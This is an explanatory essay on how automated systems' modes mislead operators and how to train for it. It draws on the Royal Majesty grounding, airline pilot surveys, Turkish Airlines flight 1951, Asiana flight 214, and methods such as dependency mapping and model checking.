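# Training operators for automation failures in which the mode is unclear

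## How an automated system's mode misleads its operator

Autopilots, ships' navigation systems, medical pumps and driver-assistance systems all have modes, which are settings or internal states that determine how the machine responds to inputs and events. The operator, the person who supervises the automation and can take control from it, has to know which mode is active, because pressing the same button or doing nothing can be safe in one mode and dangerous in another. Some accidents begin when the operator is wrong about the mode. Such failures are hard to train for because the trainee has to learn to act when nobody can yet tell what the machine is doing. Most of the evidence on how to train for them comes from aviation. People who oversee AI systems now face a related problem, but no manual lists the states their systems can be in.

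### The terms, in a car

Suppose a car has two cruise control modes. The plain mode holds whatever speed the driver sets. The adaptive mode also slows the car when its radar detects a slower vehicle ahead. A small dashboard symbol, the mode annunciation, shows which mode is active. A driver who mistakes the plain mode for the adaptive one will keep her foot off the brake as she approaches a slower truck. Her failure to brake is a mode error, an action or omission that would suit the mode the operator believes is active but not the one that is.

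The driver may have pressed the wrong button, or the car may have left the adaptive mode by itself because slush covered the radar and the software fell back to the plain mode. An indirect mode change is one that the operator did not directly command. It can come from the system's own logic, from a sensor or as a side effect of another input, such as touching the brake pedal, which puts a typical cruise control into standby.

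Mode awareness means knowing which mode is active, what it will do next and what will make it change. The driver can see the active mode from the symbol, but to know the other two she needs a mental model, a working idea of how the system behaves and why. When the car fails to slow down and she wonders what is wrong with it, she experiences an automation surprise, which occurs when a system's behaviour contradicts what its operator expected.

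By the time an automated system surprises its operator, the misunderstanding may be minutes or hours old. Woods and Sarter (1998), in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, trace such surprises to a mismatch between what the system is set up to do and what its user thinks it is set up to do. A wrong input or an indirect mode change can cause this mismatch. Woods and Sarter consider the risk highest when the automation acts without an immediately preceding instruction, the user's mental model is incomplete, and the machine gives weak feedback about what it is doing and will do.

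### Four cases that need different preparation

"The operator was confused about the mode" can describe quite different situations. In the car they look like this:

- The mode changed and the driver did not notice. She needs to know what triggers a change, and she needs the habit of looking at the annunciation after each trigger.
- The mode is the one she expects, but a failed sensor feeds it. The adaptive mode is on, the symbol correctly shows it, and the radar does not register the truck. Looking at the symbol again gets her nowhere. Looking at the road does.
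- The display is wrong or ambiguous. The symbol has frozen, or the designer used nearly the same symbol for both modes. She needs a second source of information, and the car probably needs a better symbol.
- Nobody told her that the function exists. She has never heard that the car can drop out of the adaptive mode by itself, so she has no reason to look for it. No amount of practice with the functions she does know will fill that hole; somebody has to give her the information.

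Advice that works in one of these cases can be useless or harmful in another. Telling operators to watch the mode display helps them catch a change they might otherwise miss, but it falsely reassures them when a radar is blind and makes matters worse when a symbol is frozen. Real accidents also tend to combine these cases.

### The grounding of the *Royal Majesty*

On 10 June 1995 the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, sailing from Bermuda to Boston with 1,509 people aboard, ran onto a shoal near Nantucket Island. It was about 17 nautical miles from where its officers thought it was. No one was hurt, but damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the voyage in *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997).

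The ship's autopilot, in a mode labelled NAV, followed a programmed track and corrected for wind and current using positions from a GPS receiver. When the receiver lost the satellite signals, it switched to dead reckoning, which estimated the ship's position from its last known position, compass heading and speed. These estimates did not account for the sideways push of wind and sea, so the autopilot could not correct for it.

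The *Royal Majesty* left the pier just after noon on 9 June. By 12:52 the antenna cable had worked loose from its connector and the receiver had changed to dead reckoning. Satellite data returned briefly at about 13:09 and disappeared for good at about 13:11. (The investigators could time this because an automatic log, which took its courses from the receiver, began to record two impossible headings in alternation.)

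The receiver signaled the change in four ways. It chirped for one second, much like a wristwatch alarm. It showed the letters SOL and DR, for a lost satellite solution and for dead reckoning, in small characters on a screen about three inches high. It marked its outgoing data as invalid. It also closed a switch to which an installer could connect an external alarm, but nobody had connected one on this ship. The receiver was in the chart room, behind the console where the officer on watch sat, so the officer probably didn't hear the chirp. The autopilot's manufacturer had not programmed the autopilot to check whether data were marked invalid. The data still carried the label of a GPS receiver, and the autopilot kept using them as satellite positions. The map on the console did not visibly change.

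A loud alarm for bad position data also stayed silent. The autopilot continuously calculated its own dead-reckoned position and compared it with the receiver's, and the alarm sounded if the two differed by more than 200 metres. Once the receiver was dead reckoning too, from the same compass and speed instrument, the two positions were bound to agree. The officers had come to depend on this alarm. In earlier GPS dropouts, which they called "chopping", the map had jumped about on the screen and the alarm had usually sounded, so they had learned to expect obvious signs of a bad GPS position.

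An east-north-easterly wind then pushed the ship off its track for a day and a half. On the master's orders, the officers plotted the position by hand every hour, but they copied the coordinates from the GPS receiver. The chart agreed with the map because both came from the same faulty source. Several other checks would have exposed the error.

| Check | What it would have revealed | What the officers did |
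|---|---|---|
| Status letters on the GPS receiver | The position no longer came from satellites | Read the coordinates and missed the letters |
| Loran-C, a separate receiver that used radio stations on land | A large and growing difference from the GPS position | The second officer did not use it; the chief officer testified to two comparisons about a mile apart |
| Sight of the buoy at the entrance to the Boston traffic lanes | The buoy on the radar was probably a different one, some 15 miles away | The chief officer could not see it for sun glare and accepted it from the map |
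| Sight of the next buoy in the lanes | The ship was not in the lanes | The second officer never saw it and told the master that he had |
| Depth alarm | Water far too shallow for the planned route, perhaps 40 minutes before the grounding | Left it at 0 metres, the harbour setting, instead of the usual 3 |
| Radar on the 12-mile range | Nantucket Island | The second officer kept the radar on 6 miles |
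| Lookouts' reports of red lights, then of blue and white water | Land and shoals where there should have been neither | The second officer acknowledged the reports and took no action |

The chief officer's two Loran-C comparisons are hard to reconcile with the drift, which must have been well over a mile by then. The NTSB concluded that nobody on the voyage was deliberately cross-checking the two receivers. At about 22:20, some 33 hours after the mode change, the ship veered and heeled without warning. The second officer took over the steering by hand. The master ran to the bridge, switched on the second radar at the 12-mile range and saw Nantucket less than ten miles off. The ship ran aground at 22:25.

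At least three of the four cases are present here. The GPS receiver changed mode and nobody noticed. The autopilot was in the mode the officers believed it was in, but its input had failed. The console map was ambiguous because it looked the same with satellite positions as with dead-reckoned ones. It is less clear whether the officers lacked knowledge of the function. They testified that they understood the letters SOL and DR and had seen them before, yet the NTSB cited a lack of knowledge about the receiver's dead-reckoning capability as evidence that they were not proficient. They may have known what the letters meant without understanding the consequences. The NTSB thought they probably did not know about the alarm's blind spot.

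The officers had little chance to learn this in training. The second officer's three weeks of on-the-job training covered fire drills and other duties as well as the bridge system, and he had no simulator session or examination. The NTSB listed inadequate training among the probable causes, along with the officers' overreliance on the automation, the system's design and the second officer's failure to act on what he was told. Checking the autopilot's mode every hour would not have been enough, because each check would have correctly shown that it was in NAV.

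### Sarter and Woods's studies of airline pilots

A grounding is a single, spectacular event. The main early source on more ordinary mode problems is the work of Nadine Sarter and David Woods at Ohio State University. *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application* (Sarter and Woods, 1993) brought together two studies of pilots and the flight management system, the computer that flies an airliner along a route and vertical profile the crew enter beforehand.

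In a survey by the researcher Earl Wiener, about 55% of experienced Boeing 757 pilots agreed that the automation still did things that surprised them, and about 20% agreed that there were modes and features they did not understand. The ratings did not include descriptions of the surprises, so Sarter and Woods sent a questionnaire to 887 pilots who flew the Boeing 737-300 for one airline, asking them to describe actual incidents. They received 135 replies, from pilots with an average of 944 hours on the type.

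The largest group of problems concerned vertical navigation, the modes in which the computer manages climbs and descents. Thirty-eight reports dealt with its logic alone. Pilots could not picture the path the computer had calculated, so they could not tell what it would do next. In one incident, air traffic control told a crew to level off at 29,000 feet instead of the planned 31,000, and the crew did not update the cruise altitude in the computer. The aircraft flew past the point where it should have begun its descent, and its speed fell from 280 to 190 knots. When the pilots started the descent themselves, the computer put the aircraft into a dive of 6,000 feet per minute to regain the calculated path.

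Another 28 reports described mode changes that the pilots had not commanded. Typically, a pilot had selected a fixed rate of climb or descent, and the system switched to a different mode by itself when that rate drove the airspeed out of its permitted range. The rate could then change dramatically without any action by the crew. Six reports came from pilots who could not leave the approach mode when they needed to. One crew, ordered to stop descending and turn left, tried two other modes without success and then switched off all the automatic flight systems.

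Only about 15% of the pilots replied, and the questionnaire invited them to recall surprises, so these numbers show which kinds of trouble exist but are weak evidence of how often each occurs. Sarter and Woods supplemented the questionnaire with observation. Sarter watched ten crews of experienced pilots through fifteen simulator sessions as they converted to the 737-300. The pilots had trouble with the basics, such as entering data in the right format, mostly in the early sessions. In the later ones they could run the standard procedures, but unusual situations exposed gaps in their understanding of how the parts of the system fitted together. A pilot might correctly describe what the automatic throttles do during take-off but be unable to apply this to an aborted take-off. The airline's line pilots had reported much the same difficulties, which suggests that ordinary flying experience does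 not reliably remove them.

In a 1998 summary of this and later work, Woods and Sarter wrote that crews who have the mode wrong usually discover it by noticing the aircraft do something odd, rather than from the displays. For example, the aircraft flies past the point where the descent should begin, or through the altitude at which it should level off. Woods and Sarter give no percentage and word the claim with some caution. If they are right, crews usually learn of the error only after the aircraft has started to go wrong, and may have little time left to recover.

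### How often it happens

Estimates from routine flying are scarce. De Boer and Hurts (2017), in *Automation surprise*, surveyed 200 Dutch airline pilots and estimated about three surprises per pilot per year. Fewer than 10% of the cases they reviewed led to an undesired aircraft state, meaning the aircraft was somewhere, or doing something, it should not have been. They estimated that a pilot has an event serious enough to report once every one to three years. Surprises were more common among pilots with less flying experience, in more complex flight modes and during duty periods longer than eight hours.

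The figure of three a year counts the surprises that pilots remembered, including minor ones. The questionnaire asked about the last time the pilot had exclaimed something like "What is it doing now?" One respondent described an aircraft that turned back towards an earlier point on its route after he had programmed a new approach. He knew why it did so and was surprised for only a fraction of a second. The count also leaves out every mode error that the crew never discovered. The officers of the *Royal Majesty*, for example, would have had nothing to report until the last few minutes of their voyage.

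*Models of Automation Surprise* (De Boer and Dekker, 2017) also reports how the surveyed pilots discovered their latest surprise. Of those who answered, 89% had noticed it themselves, an alerting system had warned 7%, and the other pilot had told 5%. This fits Woods and Sarter's account but does not confirm it, because a pilot who "noticed it himself" could have done so from the mode annunciation or from the movement of the aircraft. It does suggest that alarms and colleagues catch few of these errors first.

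De Boer and Hurts conclude that the surprises come from the complexity of systems and their interfaces, not from cognitive errors by pilots. Their survey asked pilots to judge their own mishaps, so it is weak evidence against cognitive error as a cause. Still, others have reached a similar view of what training can achieve. The Commercial Aviation Safety Team, a US body of government and industry, wrote of errors with flight management systems that "it has not been possible to mitigate them completely through training" (quoted by de Boer and Dekker), though it added that the training could be better. In *General Aviation Training for "Automation Surprise"*, an opinion piece on light aircraft, King (2011) goes further and doubts that anyone can eliminate the surprises, because no pilot can reproduce the software's logic in his head. He still wants more training, covering both the structure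 of the automation and standard procedures.

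## Finding the modes that can mislead

An airline can train even a pilot who has never flown a large transport aircraft to fly a highly automated airliner in as few as five weeks. According to Dekker (2009), in *Report of the Flight Crew Human Factors Investigation*, training departments cope by teaching a basic set of modes and leaving the others until the pilot is already flying passengers, which can postpone the more complicated and riskier functions. A training designer therefore has to choose which failures to cover in the classroom and the simulator. The designer can look for candidates in incident reports, in a map of the sensors and actuators that each mode depends on, and in a formal comparison of the machine with the operator's model of it.

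### Incident reports

Incident reports are the obvious place to start because they describe real events. A designer can sort them by the mode involved, what triggered the problem and how the operators discovered it. An airline using Sarter and Woods's questionnaire, for example, would have spent training time on vertical navigation and on mode changes the pilot had not commanded.

But a report exists only if somebody noticed the event and thought it worth writing up. The Dutch Safety Board's *Crashed during approach, Boeing 737-800, near Amsterdam Schiphol airport, 25 February 2009* (2010) has unusually good figures on how many events go unreported. They concern the radio altimeter, which measures an aircraft's height above the ground by timing a radio echo.

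On one Turkish Airlines Boeing 737-800, a recorder registered 148 false radio heights over ten months and 1,143 flights. Pilots reported only a few of them, and could not have seen some because the cockpit displays show no radio height above 2,500 feet. On 23 and 24 February 2009, the two days before the aircraft crashed, false heights put its automatic throttle into a landing mode far too early. Both crews switched off the automation and landed safely. Neither recorded the event, because the problem had not recurred on the return flight or nobody could reproduce it on the ground.

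The manufacturer saw even less of the problem. Boeing estimated that altimeters across this family of aircraft gave a false height without a warning 456 times in 2008. It had 15 reports for that year of false heights that affected the automatic flight system, and only two of those involved the throttle's landing mode. Boeing's safety review board had looked at two such events in 2004, one at 2,100 feet and one at 1,200, and concluded that they posed no safety problem, apparently because it considered a repeat below 500 feet unlikely and thought pilots had enough indications to step in. The Dutch Safety Board thought Boeing should have seen the danger then.

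It makes more sense to treat one well-described report as a clue to a mechanism, and then work out what else that mechanism could do, than to rank failures by how many reports they have. Ranking by number of reports would have put this failure near the bottom of any training list.

### Mapping what each mode depends on

A dependency map records the sensors that supply each mode with data, the actuators the mode moves, the conditions that switch it on, and what the operator sees when it is on. The designer then takes one sensor at a time, supposes that it gives a false value without a fault warning, and traces everything that value affects.

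Turkish Airlines flight 1951 shows what such a map has to contain. The Boeing 737-800 was approaching Amsterdam with 135 people aboard. The first officer was flying, supervised by a captain who was also his instructor, and a third pilot was observing. The aircraft's right radio altimeter worked, but its left one read minus 8 feet.

The first officer was using the right autopilot, which took its height from the right altimeter. The autothrottle, the system that moves the thrust levers, took its height from the left altimeter whichever autopilot was flying. It would have switched to the right altimeter if the left one had flagged a fault, but the left one labeled its reading "normal".

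The autothrottle has a mode called retard flare for the last moments of a landing. It pulls the thrust levers back to idle and keeps them there. According to the Dutch Safety Board, four conditions have to hold before it comes on:

- The radio height is below 27 feet.
- The flaps are out by more than 12.5 degrees.
- The autothrottle is controlling the aircraft's speed.
- The aircraft is neither flying to a selected altitude nor holding one.

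The false reading satisfied the height condition, and the crew met the others by flying a normal approach. Air traffic control had kept them at 2,000 feet until they were so close to the runway that they had to descend from above to join the glide path, the radio beam that guides aircraft down to land. When they selected a descent of 1,400 feet per minute, the aircraft stopped holding its altitude. All four conditions now held, and the thrust levers moved to idle.

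The crew wanted idle thrust at that point because they had to descend and slow down at the same time. Dekker calculates that the aircraft behaved as they expected for 70 seconds. The speed should then have steadied at 144 knots, but it kept falling. The autopilot kept raising the nose to stay on the glide path. At about 460 feet and 107 knots, the stick shaker, which rattles the control columns to warn of a stall, went off. The first officer pushed the thrust levers forward, but the autothrottle was still on and pulled them back. Nine seconds after the warning, with the autothrottle off, the levers went fully forward. By then the aircraft had stalled and, at 350 feet, was too low to recover. Nine people died, including all three pilots.

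The crew had plenty of signs that something was wrong:

| What appeared in the cockpit | Why it appeared |
|---|---|
| Repeated landing-gear warnings, some of them far above landing height | The warnings coincided with the false height |
| Minus 8 feet on the captain's display and a correct height on the first officer's | Each display used the altimeter on its own side |
| The left autopilot would not engage | Its computer had stored the false height |
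| RETARD on both displays, where the crew's selection should have produced MCP SPD | The autothrottle had gone into retard flare |
| The steering guidance bars vanished from the captain's display | The left computer removes them below 50 feet |
| An amber "speed brake do not arm" light came on together with the normal green one | The two altimeters disagreed |
| Speed below 144 knots, a rising nose and, at 126 knots, a flashing frame around the speed | The engines were idling while the autopilot held the glide path |

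Before the speed dropped too low, only the word RETARD indicated the autothrottle's mode, and it was ambiguous. The 737 also shows RETARD for a harmless mode used in ordinary descents, after which the autothrottle resumes protecting the speed. A pilot who knew the system very well might have asked why MCP SPD was missing. Dekker doubts that a first officer on his 17th flight in the aircraft would have had that knowledge ready.

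The pilots identified the faulty part. The captain said "radio altimeter" during the descent, and the observing pilot later remarked on the failure. But they did not know how the left altimeter affected the throttle, and no manual or course for pilots of the aircraft explained it. According to the manual, two independent altimeters fed two flight control computers. According to the computer-based course, the autothrottle took its commands from "the" flight control computer. A pilot who put these together would reasonably conclude that a bad left altimeter did not matter while the right computer was flying.

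With the map in hand, an instructor can also work from the symptoms back to the part. A gear warning, an autopilot that refuses to engage and a pair of missing guidance bars look like three minor faults. On the map they meet at the left altimeter, and one more connection leads from there to the thrust levers. (Whether pilots who have learned such connections actually use them under pressure is a question for experiments.)

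The map alone does not show which failures deserve the most time. After the accident, the Board learned of four similar incidents with this family of aircraft. All four crews landed safely. They had been on the glide path in a settled approach, where there is no steep descent to explain thrust levers that go to idle and stay there. Counting the two flights just before the accident, six crews coped with much the same fault. Six is a small number, and crews who coped are the ones who can report what happened. Still, these cases suggest that the fault was so dangerous on flight 1951 because its first effects looked normal during that approach. For each silent sensor failure, the designer should therefore identify the phases of the operation in which the resulting behaviour would be just what the operator wanted, and put those combinations at the top of the list.

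Dekker and the Board disagree about how much the crew should have caught. The Board cites the crew's failure to monitor speed and pitch, and notes that the airline's rules required them to abandon the approach at 1,000 feet because they had not finished preparing for the landing. Dekker replies that the crew would have had to notice that something had not happened: the speed had not stopped falling and the mode had not changed. He cites research showing that people are very bad at this. Both views support using an exercise in which the trainee has to notice that an expected change has not happened.

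### Comparing the machine with the operator's model

A dependency map starts from a broken part, but modes can also mislead when every part works, because of the order in which things happen. To find these cases, an analyst can describe the machine and the operator's mental model in the same form and use a computer to search for places where they differ. In *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises*, Rushby (2002) did this with model checking, a technique in which a program searches a system's possible behaviours for one that breaks a stated rule.

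The description of the machine has four ingredients:

- the states it can be in
- the commands the operator can give
- the automatic transitions, which are the changes of state that happen without a command
- the display that goes with each state

The operator's model is a similar but usually shorter list of the states she distinguishes and what she thinks each event will lead to. The analyst starts both models in matching states, applies the same event to both and records the resulting pair of states, one from each model. From each new pair, the analyst tries every event that could come next, until no new pairs appear. This search finds every pair in which the operator expects something the machine will not do.

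Because some events don't reach the operator, Degani and Heymann's *Formal Verification of Human-Automation Interaction* distinguishes observed, masked and unobserved events. After an observed event, the machine and the operator's model both move to their next states. A masked event gives the same indication as some other event, so the operator's model can follow only the indication. For example, going into retard flare on the 737 was a masked event because RETARD could have meant either of two modes. After an unobserved event, the machine changes state but the operator's model doesn't. The design passes if the operator's model allows for everything the machine does and no reachable pair of machine state and model state violates the task's requirements.

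Here is a small invented autopilot that climbs at a rate chosen by the pilot and levels off at an altitude she has selected. (The table leaves out what happens when she selects a new altitude.)

| Machine state | Display | Aircraft gets near the altitude | Aircraft reaches the altitude | Pilot adjusts the climb rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armed climb | CLIMB, ALT ARMED | Changes to Capture | Cannot happen | Stays in Armed climb |
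| Capture | CAPTURE | Already near | Changes to Hold | Changes to Unarmed climb |
| Hold | HOLD | Already there | Already there | Changes to Unarmed climb |
| Unarmed climb | CLIMB | No change | No change, the aircraft keeps climbing | Stays in Unarmed climb |

The pilot's own model has three states: climbing to the altitude, level, and climbing away from the altitude. She believes that she can adjust the climb rate at any time on the way up and the aircraft will still stop where she told it to. That is true for most of the climb, so experience keeps confirming it. Suppose too that she does not register the word CAPTURE when it appears, which makes the change to Capture an unobserved event. One path through the search then looks like this:

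| Event | Machine | Pilot's model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Armed climb | Climbing to the altitude | Both lead to a level-off |
| Aircraft gets near the altitude | Capture | Climbing to the altitude | Both lead to a level-off |
| Pilot adjusts the climb rate | Unarmed climb | Climbing to the altitude | Flagged: she expects a level-off that will not come |
| Aircraft reaches the altitude | Unarmed climb | Level | Flagged: the aircraft is still climbing |

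Four machine states and three operator states make twelve pairs. The events can produce six of them, and only these two are bad. The surprise comes in the last row. At 1,500 feet per minute the aircraft climbs 25 feet every second, so a pilot who takes 12 seconds to notice is already 300 feet too high. The search flags the problem one row earlier, while the aircraft is still below the target altitude and she has time to correct it, though the only sign at that point is that the words ALT ARMED are missing.

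Rushby's worked case is a real incident with an MD-88 airliner. The crew were climbing to 5,000 feet, and the autopilot had just begun to level off when the captain changed the climb rate. This took the autopilot out of its capture mode with no level-off armed, and the aircraft climbed through 5,000 feet. The real autopilot had more climb modes than the invented one in the table, but the same input at the same moment cancelled the level-off. The case also helps with choosing what to teach. A captain who reaches for the control just as the mode changes has hardly any chance to read the new annunciation first, but he can learn to check after every adjustment that the level-off is still armed.

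### The smallest model that is good enough

Nobody can teach an operator everything a complex machine might do. In *A Knowledge-based Treatment of Human-Automation Systems*, Moses and Shamo (2013) instead require the operator's knowledge to be sound and adequate. It is sound if what she believes about the system is true, and adequate if she can always tell when the system is behaving wrongly, even if she could not have predicted what it would do.

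A designer can use the comparison to find the smallest model that meets such a standard. The designer starts with the distinction the task requires, which for the invented autopilot is whether the aircraft will stop at the selected altitude if the pilot does nothing more. It will in Armed climb, Capture and Hold, so those modes form one group, separate from Unarmed climb, where it won't.

Then the designer checks whether every event treats the members of a group alike. Adjusting the climb rate does not. In Armed climb it changes nothing important, while in Capture and Hold it leads to Unarmed climb. Armed climb therefore needs a group of its own. Capture and Hold can stay together, since every event that is possible in both has the same result. No further split is necessary, and the pilot has to learn three states:

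- climbing with the level-off armed
- levelling off or already level
- climbing with nothing to stop the aircraft

Her faulty model also had three states, but it grouped Capture with the climb instead of with level flight. One sentence corrects the model without making it bigger: once the aircraft has started to level off, adjusting the climb rate cancels the level-off.

The smallest model works only if the display lets the operator tell its states apart. Andre and Degani (1997), in *Do You Know What Mode You're In?*, give an example from Degani's own car. One rainy night he set the cruise control to 40 miles per hour in slow traffic. When the traffic sped up, he pressed the accelerator, drove at 60 for about ten miles, and forgot that the cruise control was still engaged. On the exit ramp he took his foot off the accelerator to slow down. Just below 40, the cruise control took over again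 and the car sped into an intersection, which luckily was empty.

The car's controls looked the same whether the cruise control was only switched on or was engaged but overridden by the driver's foot on the accelerator. Andre and Degani conclude that even a driver with a perfect model of the system could not have told which mode the car was in unless he remembered what he had pressed. They leave memory out deliberately because they think the display should make it unnecessary. A training designer who finds two modes that look the same should report them to the display's designers. The invented autopilot would have the same defect if it did not show ALT ARMED.

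### Where the comparison fails

The number of states grows very quickly. A machine with 20 two-way settings can have more than a million combinations, and pairing each of them with the operator's possible beliefs multiplies the total again. A realistic analysis needs still more. Bolton and Bass (2010), in *Formally verifying human–automation interaction as part of a system model*, combined separate models of the mission, the operator's task, the interface, the automation and the surroundings, all for one programmable device. Analysts have to simplify, and Bolton, Bass and Siminiceanu, in *Using Formal Verification to Evaluate Human-Automation Interaction*, are careful to describe formal verification as a proof about an "appropriately scaled model". The search cannot flag anything the analyst left out. If nobody includes the event "the altimeter reads minus 8 and reports no fault", the search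 will never find flight 1951. The dependency map is a good source of such events. (AI systems, for which nobody has a list of states at all, are out of the method's reach.)

The description of the machine may also be wrong. After the accident, investigators tested the eight certified versions of the 737's autothrottle software, four from each of two manufacturers, and found that they did not all respond to false heights in the same way. One manufacturer's software could go into retard flare on heights labelled "non computed data", although its designers had intended the autothrottle to ignore such data. An analyst working from the design documents would have ruled this out. The Dutch Safety Board also objected that one airline might fly several of these versions without telling its pilots that they differed. No single model would be right for such a fleet.

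The weakest part is usually the description of the operator. Engineers can consult a machine's design, but a model of a person has to account for psychological and social factors that are hard to formalize, as Wang and Pinto (2023) point out in *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems*. A designer can take the operator's model from the manual, but that generic version may not match what any actual operator believes. Interviews and observation get closer to real beliefs, but those beliefs vary from person to person and change with use. Moses and Shamo note that a model that began as correct training can pick up unproven and perhaps false additions over the years. Degani's mistake on the exit ramp came from forgetting that cruise control was engaged, not from a false belief about how it works.

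Even Dekker's careful reconstruction of what the crew of flight 1951 believed has this weakness, because he worked it out from the manuals and the course. The cockpit recording shows that the pilots knew about the altimeter fault, but not what they thought it would affect. A generic model is still worth checking, because a trap in the manual's version could catch anyone who learned from the manual. Rushby therefore treats each divergence as a reason to consider changing the training materials or procedures as well as the design. The designer can then repeat the search with the models that experienced operators describe in interviews. If a trap appears only in those models, it comes from something the operators learned on the job, and a course for beginners will not remove it.

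## What manuals and bulletins must tell the operator

Once a designer knows which modes can mislead operators, the operators need to know too. The manufacturer describes these modes mainly in the operating manual and sends out bulletins when it learns something new. In aviation, the regulator can also issue an airworthiness directive, which makes a change to the aircraft or its manual compulsory.

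### Seven questions about a mode

For the adaptive cruise control in the earlier example, a good manual entry would answer these questions:

- What engages it? The driver presses a button while the car is above a minimum speed.
- What ends it? The driver brakes or presses the button again, or slush covers the radar.
- What does it depend on? It depends on one radar behind the front grille.
- What does the car stop doing? If the software falls back to the plain mode, the car no longer slows for traffic.
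- How does the car display it? A symbol on the dashboard shows it, and the entry should print the similar symbol for the plain mode next to it.
- How does it look when it fails? The symbol may stay lit while the car keeps its speed behind a slower truck.
- How does the driver leave it? She presses the brake pedal.

A manual or bulletin that describes only what a mode does leaves out which functions are lost and what happens in a failure. The manual and course for the pilots of flight 1951 described the autothrottle but did not explain which altimeter it depended on. In the Asiana and 737 MAX accidents, other information was missing or hard to find.

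### Asiana flight 214 and the HOLD mode

On 6 July 2013 an Asiana Airlines Boeing 777 with 307 people aboard hit the seawall in front of a San Francisco runway in clear weather, and three passengers died. The NTSB's *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall, Asiana Airlines Flight 214* (2014) traces the accident partly to an autothrottle mode called HOLD.

HOLD makes sense only together with another mode, flight level change, which the 777 displays as FLCH SPD. In that mode the aircraft climbs or descends to an altitude the pilot has selected. The autopilot keeps the speed right by raising or lowering the nose, and the autothrottle supplies the thrust for the climb or descent. If the pilot moves the thrust levers by hand, the autothrottle changes to HOLD. Its motors let go, and the levers stay where the pilot puts them. Cox (2014), in *Automation exceptions and flight path management*,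 gives Boeing's reason for this design. On older aircraft, a pilot who wanted to adjust the thrust briefly had to switch the autothrottle off. (Cox was an NTSB investigator on the case.)

HOLD is harmless while the autopilot controls the speed by raising or lowering the nose. If the pilot disconnects the autopilot and uses the nose to follow a path to the runway, no automatic system controls the speed.

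The 777 has a low-speed safeguard that pilots call wake-up. If the speed stays below a minimum for one second, an inactive autothrottle comes on by itself and restores the speed. But wake-up does not work in HOLD, because the autothrottle already counts as active in that mode.

The trainee flying the aircraft was an experienced captain with about 33 hours of airline flying on the 777. The instructor beside him had more than 3,200 hours on it but was supervising a trainee for the first time. The runway's glide path beam was out of service, so they approached by eye, and they let the aircraft get too high. To descend faster, the trainee selected FLCH SPD. He had apparently forgotten that less than a minute earlier he had set the selected altitude to 3,000 feet, in case they had to abandon the landing. The aircraft was at about 1,500 feet, so it began to climb.

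Albright (2020) reproduces the NTSB's timings for what followed:

| Local time | Event |
|---|---|
| 11:26:26 | FLCH SPD comes on and the autothrottle starts to add thrust |
| 11:26:29 | The autopilot disconnects at 169 knots |
| 11:26:33 | The thrust levers, which the trainee has pulled back, reach idle and the autothrottle changes to HOLD |
| 11:26:43 | The trainee's flight director goes off and the instructor's stays on |
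| 11:27:15 | The aircraft passes 500 feet at 137 knots, the speed the crew had selected |
| 11:27:23 | The speed drops below 132 knots, the reference speed for landing |
| 11:27:31 | The aircraft is at 219 feet and 122 knots, and all four approach lights beside the runway are red |
| 11:27:39 | A warning chime sounds at 124 feet and 114 knots |
| 11:27:43 | The instructor says "speed" and pushes the thrust levers forward |
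| 11:27:46 | The stick shaker warns of a stall |

(A flight director is a display of steering guidance. Each pilot has one.)

At 500 feet the speed looked right at 137 knots, but it was still falling. The engines were at about 24% on the gauge, when the approach called for about 56%. As on flight 1951, the crew had wanted idle thrust while they were too high and too fast, so the position of the levers gave them no early reason to suspect a problem.

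Boeing's threshold for wake-up was 8 knots below the reference speed, or 124 knots here. The aircraft was already below that speed about twelve seconds before the instructor pushed the levers forward. Rosenkrans (2015) reports in *Lasting Impact*, from a talk by the investigators, that the trainee believed the autothrottle would control the speed again after he had moved the levers, and that wake-up would in any case guarantee a safe minimum speed.

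### What the 777's manual and training contained

The exception was in Boeing's manual. *777 THR mode logic* (Uplinker, 2024), a pilot's forum post, quotes the passage as the NTSB printed it. The passage describes how the autothrottle can activate to prevent a stall, then adds two notes. The first is that the autothrottle will not activate by itself when the vertical mode is FLCH, or in some phases of take-off and landing. The second is that during a descent in a mode called VNAV SPD, the autothrottle may activate in HOLD without protecting against a stall.

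So a careful reader could have found the fact, but a pilot in the trainee's position would have had trouble applying it. The note that covered his case referred to FLCH, but by then he had disconnected the autopilot, and the instructor had turned off the trainee's flight director at his request. He could easily have thought he was no longer in FLCH. His display showed HOLD, which appeared only in the note about a different kind of descent. Uplinker adds that the label is misleading. When pilots "hold" a heading or an altitude, the automation actively maintains it, but the autothrottle maintains nothing in HOLD.

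On Asiana flight 214, with the autopilot off, having both flight directors off at the same time would have put the autothrottle back into its speed mode, which would have maintained 137 knots. The NTSB's *Operational Factors* slides note that neither the operations manual nor the training manual mentioned this effect. Asiana's pilots had an informal habit of switching both flight directors off and then turning the instructor's back on, but on flight 214 the two were never off together. A pilot who didn't know that this habit restored speed control had little reason to make sure both were off before turning one back on.

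According to Cox, the training slides left out the exception, and the simulator exercise that demonstrated wake-up did not show how HOLD could block it. Pilots therefore practised with the safeguard only where it worked, and such an exercise may well strengthen the false belief that it always works.

Even so, a ground instructor had warned about the exception in a class the trainee attended. *FLCH* (maui, 2019), another pilot's forum post, quotes the NTSB's account of a second instructor who gave a class that included the trainee a similar warning and advised students not to use FLCH to descend late in the approach. The trainee had heard the essential fact at least twice, if the student who told investigators this remembered correctly, but hearing it was not enough to change what he expected from the aircraft.

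The first instructor had no full explanation to pass on. FlightGlobal (2014) reports that the autothrottle had failed to maintain speed for him three times and that he "still didn't understand it". He called it an anomaly, although the system was working as Boeing had designed it. Asiana did not change its manuals or ask Boeing about it.

An FAA test pilot flying a 787, which has a similar autothrottle, told investigators that he had not understood the feature either. The head of training at another large 777 operator did not think it was widely known among pilots. According to AIN's *Asiana 214* (2014), Roger Cox answered at the NTSB's meeting that Boeing had used the same logic on its wide-body aircraft since the 767 of the early 1980s. This suggests that the logic rarely leads to an accident, but it also means that there had been about thirty years in which to explain it in manuals and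 courses.

### What investigators concluded about Asiana

The NTSB named the crew's errors as the probable cause. The pilots mismanaged the descent, unintentionally switched off the automatic speed control, monitored the speed poorly and abandoned the landing too late. The NTSB said the contributing factors included the pilots' tiredness, poor communication between them, and the complexity of the autothrottle and autopilot systems, which Boeing's documentation and Asiana's training had described inadequately.

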